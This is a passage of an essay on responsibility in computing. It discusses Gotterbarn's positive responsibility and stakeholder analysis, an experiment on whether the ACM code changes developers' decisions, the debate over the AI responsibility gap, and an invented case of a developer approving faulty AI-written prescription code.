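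Gotterbarn's example is the Aegis radar system on the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Aegis met all its requirements, but he says its designers had not considered the sailors who would use it or the conditions they would work in. He considers the interface a primary factor in the shooting.

The procedure has four steps:

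1. The analyst lists the stakeholders, meaning everyone the project may affect. She asks whose daily routine or work it will change, whose job, livelihood or community it will affect, and whose experiences will be different. A software tool suggests a standard list for each type of project, and she can add to it.
2. She lists the tasks that make up the project.
3. For each task and each stakeholder, she works through 32 questions. They ask, for example, whether the task might cause the stakeholder harm, waste the stakeholder's resources or ignore the stakeholder's needs. Gotterbarn drew the questions from codes of ethics and from the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten moral rules, such as "Don't deceive" and "Keep your promises".
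4. When an answer reveals a problem, she records it, judges how significant it is and proposes a solution. The team may then change the task, drop it or add a new one.

Analysts can return to an earlier step when they think of another stakeholder. They can also use the procedure before a project starts, to check whether it is ready, and again when writing the requirements.

In NewLand, asking whose work the system would change would put the clerks on the list. Asking whether the task of designing the screens might ignore the clerks' needs would then prompt Joanne to add another task, such as collecting the paper forms. So the idea can be applied, at least where the affected people are easy to find.

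However, a project with 20 tasks and ten stakeholders would generate 6,400 questions. The tool includes a button for answering "no" on behalf of all the stakeholders at once, which saves time but also makes it easy to treat the exercise as paperwork. The analyst must still decide which stakeholders are too remote to include and which harms are significant. Stieb could reply that these are the difficult parts, and that the procedure leaves them to the developer.

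The published results are favourable but hard to interpret. In 2002 Gotterbarn reported in one sentence that tests in Britain and the United States had helped teams identify project risks early. Gotterbarn and Rogerson (2005), in *Responsible Risk Assessment with Software Development*, described successful use on projects in different domains and on several continents. They said the process had reduced or eliminated the effects of many previously undetected risks, and took this as strong evidence that narrow project objectives are a root cause of failure. But neither the 2002 paper nor the 2005 abstract mentions a comparison group. A procedure with 32 questions about harm will turn up some possible harms. To show that it prevents failures, researchers would have to compare similar projects with and without it, preferably including some that used a simpler checklist.

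### Does a code change what developers decide?

Stieb also says in the abstract that positive responsibility "does not effectively change computing practice". No experiment has tested that claim directly, but in a closely related one, McNamara and colleagues tested whether the ACM's code of ethics affects developers' decisions. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience.

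All participants imagined they had just joined a company as a lead developer. The researchers told a randomly chosen group of 29 students and 49 professionals that the ACM code was central to the company's culture, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the others only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then read 11 short scenarios and, for each, chose between two actions or answered "unsure". Many scenarios were based on problems that programmers had posted on an online forum, about subjects such as collecting user data, code quality and honesty towards customers. Two resembled well-known scandals, including Volkswagen's.

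Seeing the code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers in any scenario, even after excluding the two students who had apparently not looked at it properly. In one scenario, participants could download company source code to a personal drive to work on it at home, or stay late at the office. About 84 per cent of the professionals chose to stay late, whether or not they had seen the code of ethics. Most gave the careful answer without it, which left little room for improvement.

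The null result is weaker than it may look, because the groups were small. On a question where opinion was about evenly split, the study had a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect only if the code shifted answers by roughly 27 percentage points among the professionals, or about 35 among the students. In the scenario about user data, 28 per cent of the students who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 44 per cent of the others. That gap could be chance or a real effect. The control group had also heard that ethics mattered at the company, so the experiment measured what the code added to a general reminder. It also measured people's stated intentions rather than their behaviour.

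Later writers have sometimes overstated the finding. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) summarises it as showing that the effectiveness of ethical codes is "almost zero". Murphy-Hill was more careful. In an NC State announcement (2018), he called it admirable for the ACM to maintain a code but said the team had been "unable to find any effect". Research in other fields is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect.

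Their review also includes Susan Harrington's 1996 study of how information systems employees judge computer abuse, such as sabotage and fraud. Codes had little effect on their judgments, while people's tendency to deny responsibility had a larger one. This fits Gotterbarn's view that denial of responsibility was the problem better than it fits his hope that a code would help correct it.

Reading a code for a few minutes is also very different from making positive responsibility a habit. In *Toward a Pedagogy of Ethical Practice*, Huff and Furchert (2014) discuss interviews with 24 people chosen as moral exemplars in computing. The exemplars often spoke of commitments that also appear in the Software Engineering Code, such as attention to what people need. Yet none mentioned any code, even when the interviewers asked about principles, and some had helped to write one. Huff and Furchert suggest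 that long practice had turned the principles into skill. The interviews did not compare the exemplars with ordinary developers, so they cannot rule out that the exemplars would have behaved just as well if nobody had ever written a code.

Huff and Furchert concluded that students should practise on real projects. In their course, teams of students interview a client, model how people use the client's system, look for ethical problems and recommend changes. The teams produced more than 50 such studies over a decade.

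The 2018 experiment also gave weak evidence that examples may work better than principles. Nineteen of the students recognised the Volkswagen story, and none of them said they would build the cheating software. Students who did not mention the story were significantly more willing to build it. The experiment did not control who knew about Volkswagen, so the students who did may have differed in other ways, such as already being more interested in ethics.

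## Whether positive responsibility closes the AI responsibility gap

In 2001, Gotterbarn was writing about programs whose instructions people had written in advance. Many AI systems instead learn from data, and some go on learning while people use them. Andreas Matthias, then at the University of Kassel, argued in 2004 that such machines can cause harm for which it would be unfair to hold any human responsible. He called this the responsibility gap. Twenty years later, Gotterbarn and Marty Wolf, a computer scientist at Bemidji State University, replied that the gap debate relies on negative responsibility, and that developers who accept positive responsibility can reduce or even eliminate the gap.

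### Matthias's learning machines

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the usual rule that the operator is responsible for what a machine does as long as it works as its maker specified, and the maker is responsible if it doesn't. A man who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The rule is fair because responsibility depends on control. The operator can learn from the operating manual how the machine will behave and decide what to do with it.

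Sometimes nobody has enough control over a machine to be responsible for what it does. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars by radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm, nobody is at fault and society bears the cost. He then imagines that the vehicle steers itself with a program that learns. It films the ground it crosses, stores an estimate of how difficult each stretch was, and uses these records to choose its route. If it now drives into a hole, the technician did not steer it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the vehicle acted on experience it had gained on Mars.

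The same thing can happen with a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower. It might leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an expensive meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that overall waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but it could not have predicted that particular wait.

Matthias gives two technical reasons why better engineering won't remove the problem. A neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections, so nobody can read and correct its knowledge the way engineers could with the written rules of older expert systems. And a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors to learn. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

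The makers of a learning lift could foresee the kind of event, if not the particular one, as with Perrow's normal accidents. They know that some of its experiments on passengers will go badly, and they could program it to answer every call within five minutes whatever it has learned. Matthias also describes a robot pet that learns to save battery power by galloping and then runs into a small child. Its maker could have limited its speed. Matthias allows in a note that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without properly advertising their dangers, so he concedes that some of the relevant decisions were under human control.

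### Gotterbarn and Wolf's reply

Gotterbarn and Wolf set out their reply in an extended abstract for the ETHICOMP conference in March 2024. They begin with the "software crisis" of the 1960s, when people blamed developers for unreliable systems. The industry became better at finding errors in programs but did less to teach people how to avoid similar ones. When developers blamed their clients' specifications, the industry responded with more precise requirements. Moral questions about what the systems were for and how people built them went unanswered.

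They believe the debate about AI repeats this mistake. People who argue for a gap look for a causal chain from the harm back to a particular event. When they can't find one in a complex AI system, they conclude that nobody is responsible, which is the old excuse of complexity. Positive responsibility doesn't depend on finding such a chain, so the lift's designers have it regardless of what the lift later learns.

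Gotterbarn and Wolf also warn that a company could use the gap to justify building harmful systems. They say Google initially did this when the scholar Safiya Noble pointed out that its search suggestions reinforced racist stereotypes.

That danger is real, but it doesn't refute Matthias, since people can misuse a true claim as an excuse. He presents the gap as a threat to morality and law, not as permission to carry on. He is also asking whom we may justly hold responsible after a machine has acted, which is a different question from whether its designers had duties beforehand.

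The two questions are still connected, because a designer can deserve blame for leaving out the five-minute limit. Positive responsibility therefore narrows the gap considerably, leaving only harm that occurs after everyone has taken proper care.

Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, similarly argue that the problem lies in how people think about responsibility and not in any advanced technology. But they connect the dispute to a much older one about how far responsibility depends on reactions such as resentment, and a code of ethics is unlikely to settle that.

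### A defence of some gaps

Gotterbarn and Wolf single out one paper that welcomes some responsibility gaps. Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) imagine a government that must choose between human officials and an AI system to decide who receives financial aid. The two are equally accurate and make the same kinds of error, so either way some people will not get money they are owed. If an official makes the error, there is also a wrongdoer, which is bad for the official, who may suffer blame, punishment or a guilty conscience.

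Following the philosopher Victor Tadros, Mainz and colleagues think that being responsible for wrongdoing is bad for a person even without these effects. They ask the reader to imagine a parent whose daughter Anna has been in a fight with Dora. One girl attacked and the other defended herself, but nobody will ever find out who attacked. The parent would still have reason to hope that it wasn't Anna. They argue that the government likewise has some reason to prefer the AI system, because then no official becomes a wrongdoer. They accept that other reasons may outweigh this one in most real cases.

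Gotterbarn and Wolf answer that such arguments misdirect the discussion by concentrating on blame. The people who choose, build and run the aid system still have duties to the applicants. If they provide no way to appeal, for example, automation has only moved the wrongdoing from the official to them.

This is a good answer when somebody has neglected a duty, but it doesn't cover an error that remains after the designers have done everything they should. In that case there is one fewer wrongdoer, and Mainz and colleagues can fairly count that as a small benefit, though it doesn't help the applicant who went without the money.

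### The code and the police systems

Gotterbarn and Wolf base their remedies on the Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct, which the ACM updated in 2018. Under Principle 2.2, professional competence starts with technical knowledge and "awareness of the social context in which their work may be deployed". Gotterbarn and Wolf also recommend Proactive CARE, a tool they advocated with M. S. Kirkpatrick in 2022 to help professionals consider the consequences of their actions beforehand.

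Their practical example comes from several international police intelligence systems that one of them helped develop. The teams tried to identify the values behind their design choices and to deal with ethical problems before they built anything. To help people find bias in the systems' inferences, they included process logs that a person could understand, and records that detailed each change and the user linked to it. They also labeled all data by reliability, which might let an officer distinguish an anonymous tip from a court record.

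These features help to prevent harm, but they are just as useful after it occurs. With a record of who changed what, an investigator knows whom to question. Gotterbarn and Wolf criticise the search for a responsible person, but their own design is better because it makes that search easier.

Logs and tags help less with the machines that worried Matthias. A neural network combines what it learned from all its training data, so a tag on each item doesn't show which items produced a particular answer.

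The code may also require too little. Under Principle 1.2, on avoiding harm, professionals should follow "generally accepted best practices" to minimise indirect harm, but a developer in a young field can follow the usual practice and still be careless. Becker (2018), in *An analysis of Principle 1.2 in the new ACM Code Of Ethics*, calls this standard much too low and cites machine learning systems that reinforce racial bias and gender inequality.

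### When careful people still cause harm

Principle 1.2 does cover harm that well-intentioned people cause. In the text that Becker reproduces, "those responsible" must undo or mitigate unintended harm as much as possible. This helps the victim and is more than Gotterbarn asked of Fred in the NewLand case, but it assumes we know who those responsible are.

Victims need compensation and an explanation, as the Therac-25 patients did, even if everyone took care and there is nobody to punish. A duty to take care beforehand doesn't determine who should provide them.

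Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that a person must answer for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type, even if she did nothing wrong. He adapts Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. The driver owes the parents an account of what happened, an assurance that he took care, and an acknowledgement of his part in it. He must not dismiss the death as bad luck that has nothing to do with him.

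With AI, many people would owe such an answer. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs a self-driving car to speed up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has bought tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. The car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the design nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan must both answer for it, and so must any testers, regulators and executives who contributed. Kiener concludes that AI produces an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap.

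This fits Gotterbarn's position well. The obligation to guard against harm is a positive responsibility, and Kiener shows how it can leave a person with something to do even when she has fulfilled it and harm occurs anyway. He admits that an abundance of responsibility creates its own problem, because nobody can demand answers from everyone involved, and picking out a few people would be arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that people might volunteer to answer. A company could make this more dependable if, before releasing a system, it named the person who will answer to anyone the system hurts. Even then, an answer would not compensate the crash victim, who may have hospital bills to pay.

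Gong (2025), in *Closing the Responsibility Gap*, proposes a rule for choosing among the candidates. When nobody seems responsible, responsibility should fall primarily on those who voluntarily and intentionally did something that made the situation uncontrolled and who expected to benefit personally. In the lift case, these would probably be the manufacturer and the building's owner. Gong holds that, in theory, every gap contains at least one such person.

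The rule seems fair for compensation, since people who hope to gain from a risk would pay for the harm it causes. It is less convincing for blame, because expecting a benefit is not a fault. It also depends heavily on what counts as a benefit. A volunteer who gives away a learning program may expect nothing except satisfaction. If satisfaction doesn't count, there may be nobody to hold responsible, and if it does, the rule will make almost everyone who works on AI responsible.

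*Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues instead that the AI responsibility gap is really either the problem of many hands or a problem about collective agency, meaning whether a group can itself be responsible. If so, Gotterbarn's treatment of NewLand would apply to AI with little change. But Matthias's cases would be difficult even if only one person were involved. Someone who builds and trains a robot alone may be just as unable to predict what it will do as a large team. One could reply that she and the robot form a collective agent, but it would still be unclear what the robot adds when someone has to apologise or pay.

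### When developers do not recognise the duty

Positive responsibility prevents harm only if people act on it. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) call the corresponding duty "active responsibility" and argue that it can have its own gap. This gap occurs when the people who design, control or use AI are not sufficiently aware of their obligations, or lack the ability or motivation to meet them.

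One of their examples is a manager at an IT company who sincerely believes her products benefit the public by making life more comfortable, and that it isn't her job to limit their effects on privacy or political freedom. Another is a soldier who knows he must use an AI weapon lawfully, but has had too little training and cannot resist pressure from his superiors. A code of ethics might help the manager, but the soldier already knows the rule and needs better training and different superiors.

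The other three gaps in their account concern responsibility for what has already happened. People may have a legitimate excuse for harm they helped to cause, which is the gap Matthias described. They may be unable to explain their own decisions, like a doctor who relies on an AI diagnosis she doesn't understand. Public agencies may also be unable to explain their decisions to citizens. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci stress that the gaps affect one another. In particular, they share Nissenbaum's worry that people who can expect to escape blame have less incentive to take care. This counts against treating blame as a distraction from positive responsibility.

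A small interview study gives some idea of what an active responsibility gap looks like at work. In *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019) interviewed six people at five companies that developed AI. All six said that considering ethics was useful to their organisation, but that their AI development practices did not take it into account. Most had taken some steps to prevent harm, but they ultimately left responsibility with the users. A doctor, for example, was expected to judge the system's output herself. The interviewees also thought users were not technical enough to benefit from knowing how the systems worked.

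Vakkuri and colleagues point out that those two beliefs are hard to combine, since a user can't properly check a system she doesn't understand. One interviewee, who worked on medical AI, felt more personally responsible than the others because patients' wellbeing was at stake, but also said that strict regulations left the team with less reason to think about ethics. The six interviews, from 2019, show people passing on responsibility without appealing to the unpredictability of learning machines, though they can't show how common these attitudes are today.

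### Approving code that an AI wrote

This invented case tests these ideas on a common task. A company that makes prescription software tells its developers to double their output by using an AI coding model. Mina, one of the developers, approves a change that the model wrote for importing patients' records from abroad. The change passes every test, but some of the foreign records use a comma as a decimal point. The new code ignores commas, so a dose of 2,5 milligrams becomes 25, and a patient falls seriously ill.

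If everyone looks for an excuse, Mina can say that the model wrote the code. Her manager, Tom, can say that she approved it, and the model's supplier can say that it told customers in its terms to check the output. All of this is true, and, as in NewLand, it leaves the patient with nobody to turn to.

Matthias's argument protects them less than it might seem to. Nobody could predict exactly what the model would write, but the code it produced does not keep learning, so Mina could read and test it before any patient depended on it. Her approval put a human back in control, if she had the time and knowledge to check the code properly.

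Positive responsibility requires her to ask where the records come from and try some awkward ones. She should also refuse to approve anything she can't understand.

Tom has to make this possible. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, suggest that a role's duties should be clear, suited to the context, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other duties. They add that nobody should require an engineer to meet a deadline that conflicts with her duty to make the product safe. If doubling output leaves Mina ten minutes for each change, Tom has given her a duty she can't fulfil, and he should lower the target or pay for more reviewers.

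Tom might reply that the company doesn't have to reverse a larger share of its changes than before, which is useful evidence that quality has held up. But if output has doubled and the share is the same, the number of bad changes has doubled too, and the figure includes only the errors that somebody noticed.

The supplier's duties are harder to define. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, in *When AI Moves Downstream*, ask what responsibility computing professionals have when other people later use their software, and whether it matters that the software is AI. This supplier could not have known about the foreign records. It could have tested whether its model tends to mishandle number formats, and warned its customers if so. Its duties would be greater if it advertised the model for medical software.

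Suppose all three did what they should and the error still got through. On Kiener's view, each of them owes the patient an answer. Under Gong's rule, the software company and the supplier should pay for the patient's treatment rather than Mina, because she was following an instruction and had much less to gain. If Mina instead had plenty of time and approved the change without reading it, she is to blame as well, and Tom's failings would not reduce her blame.
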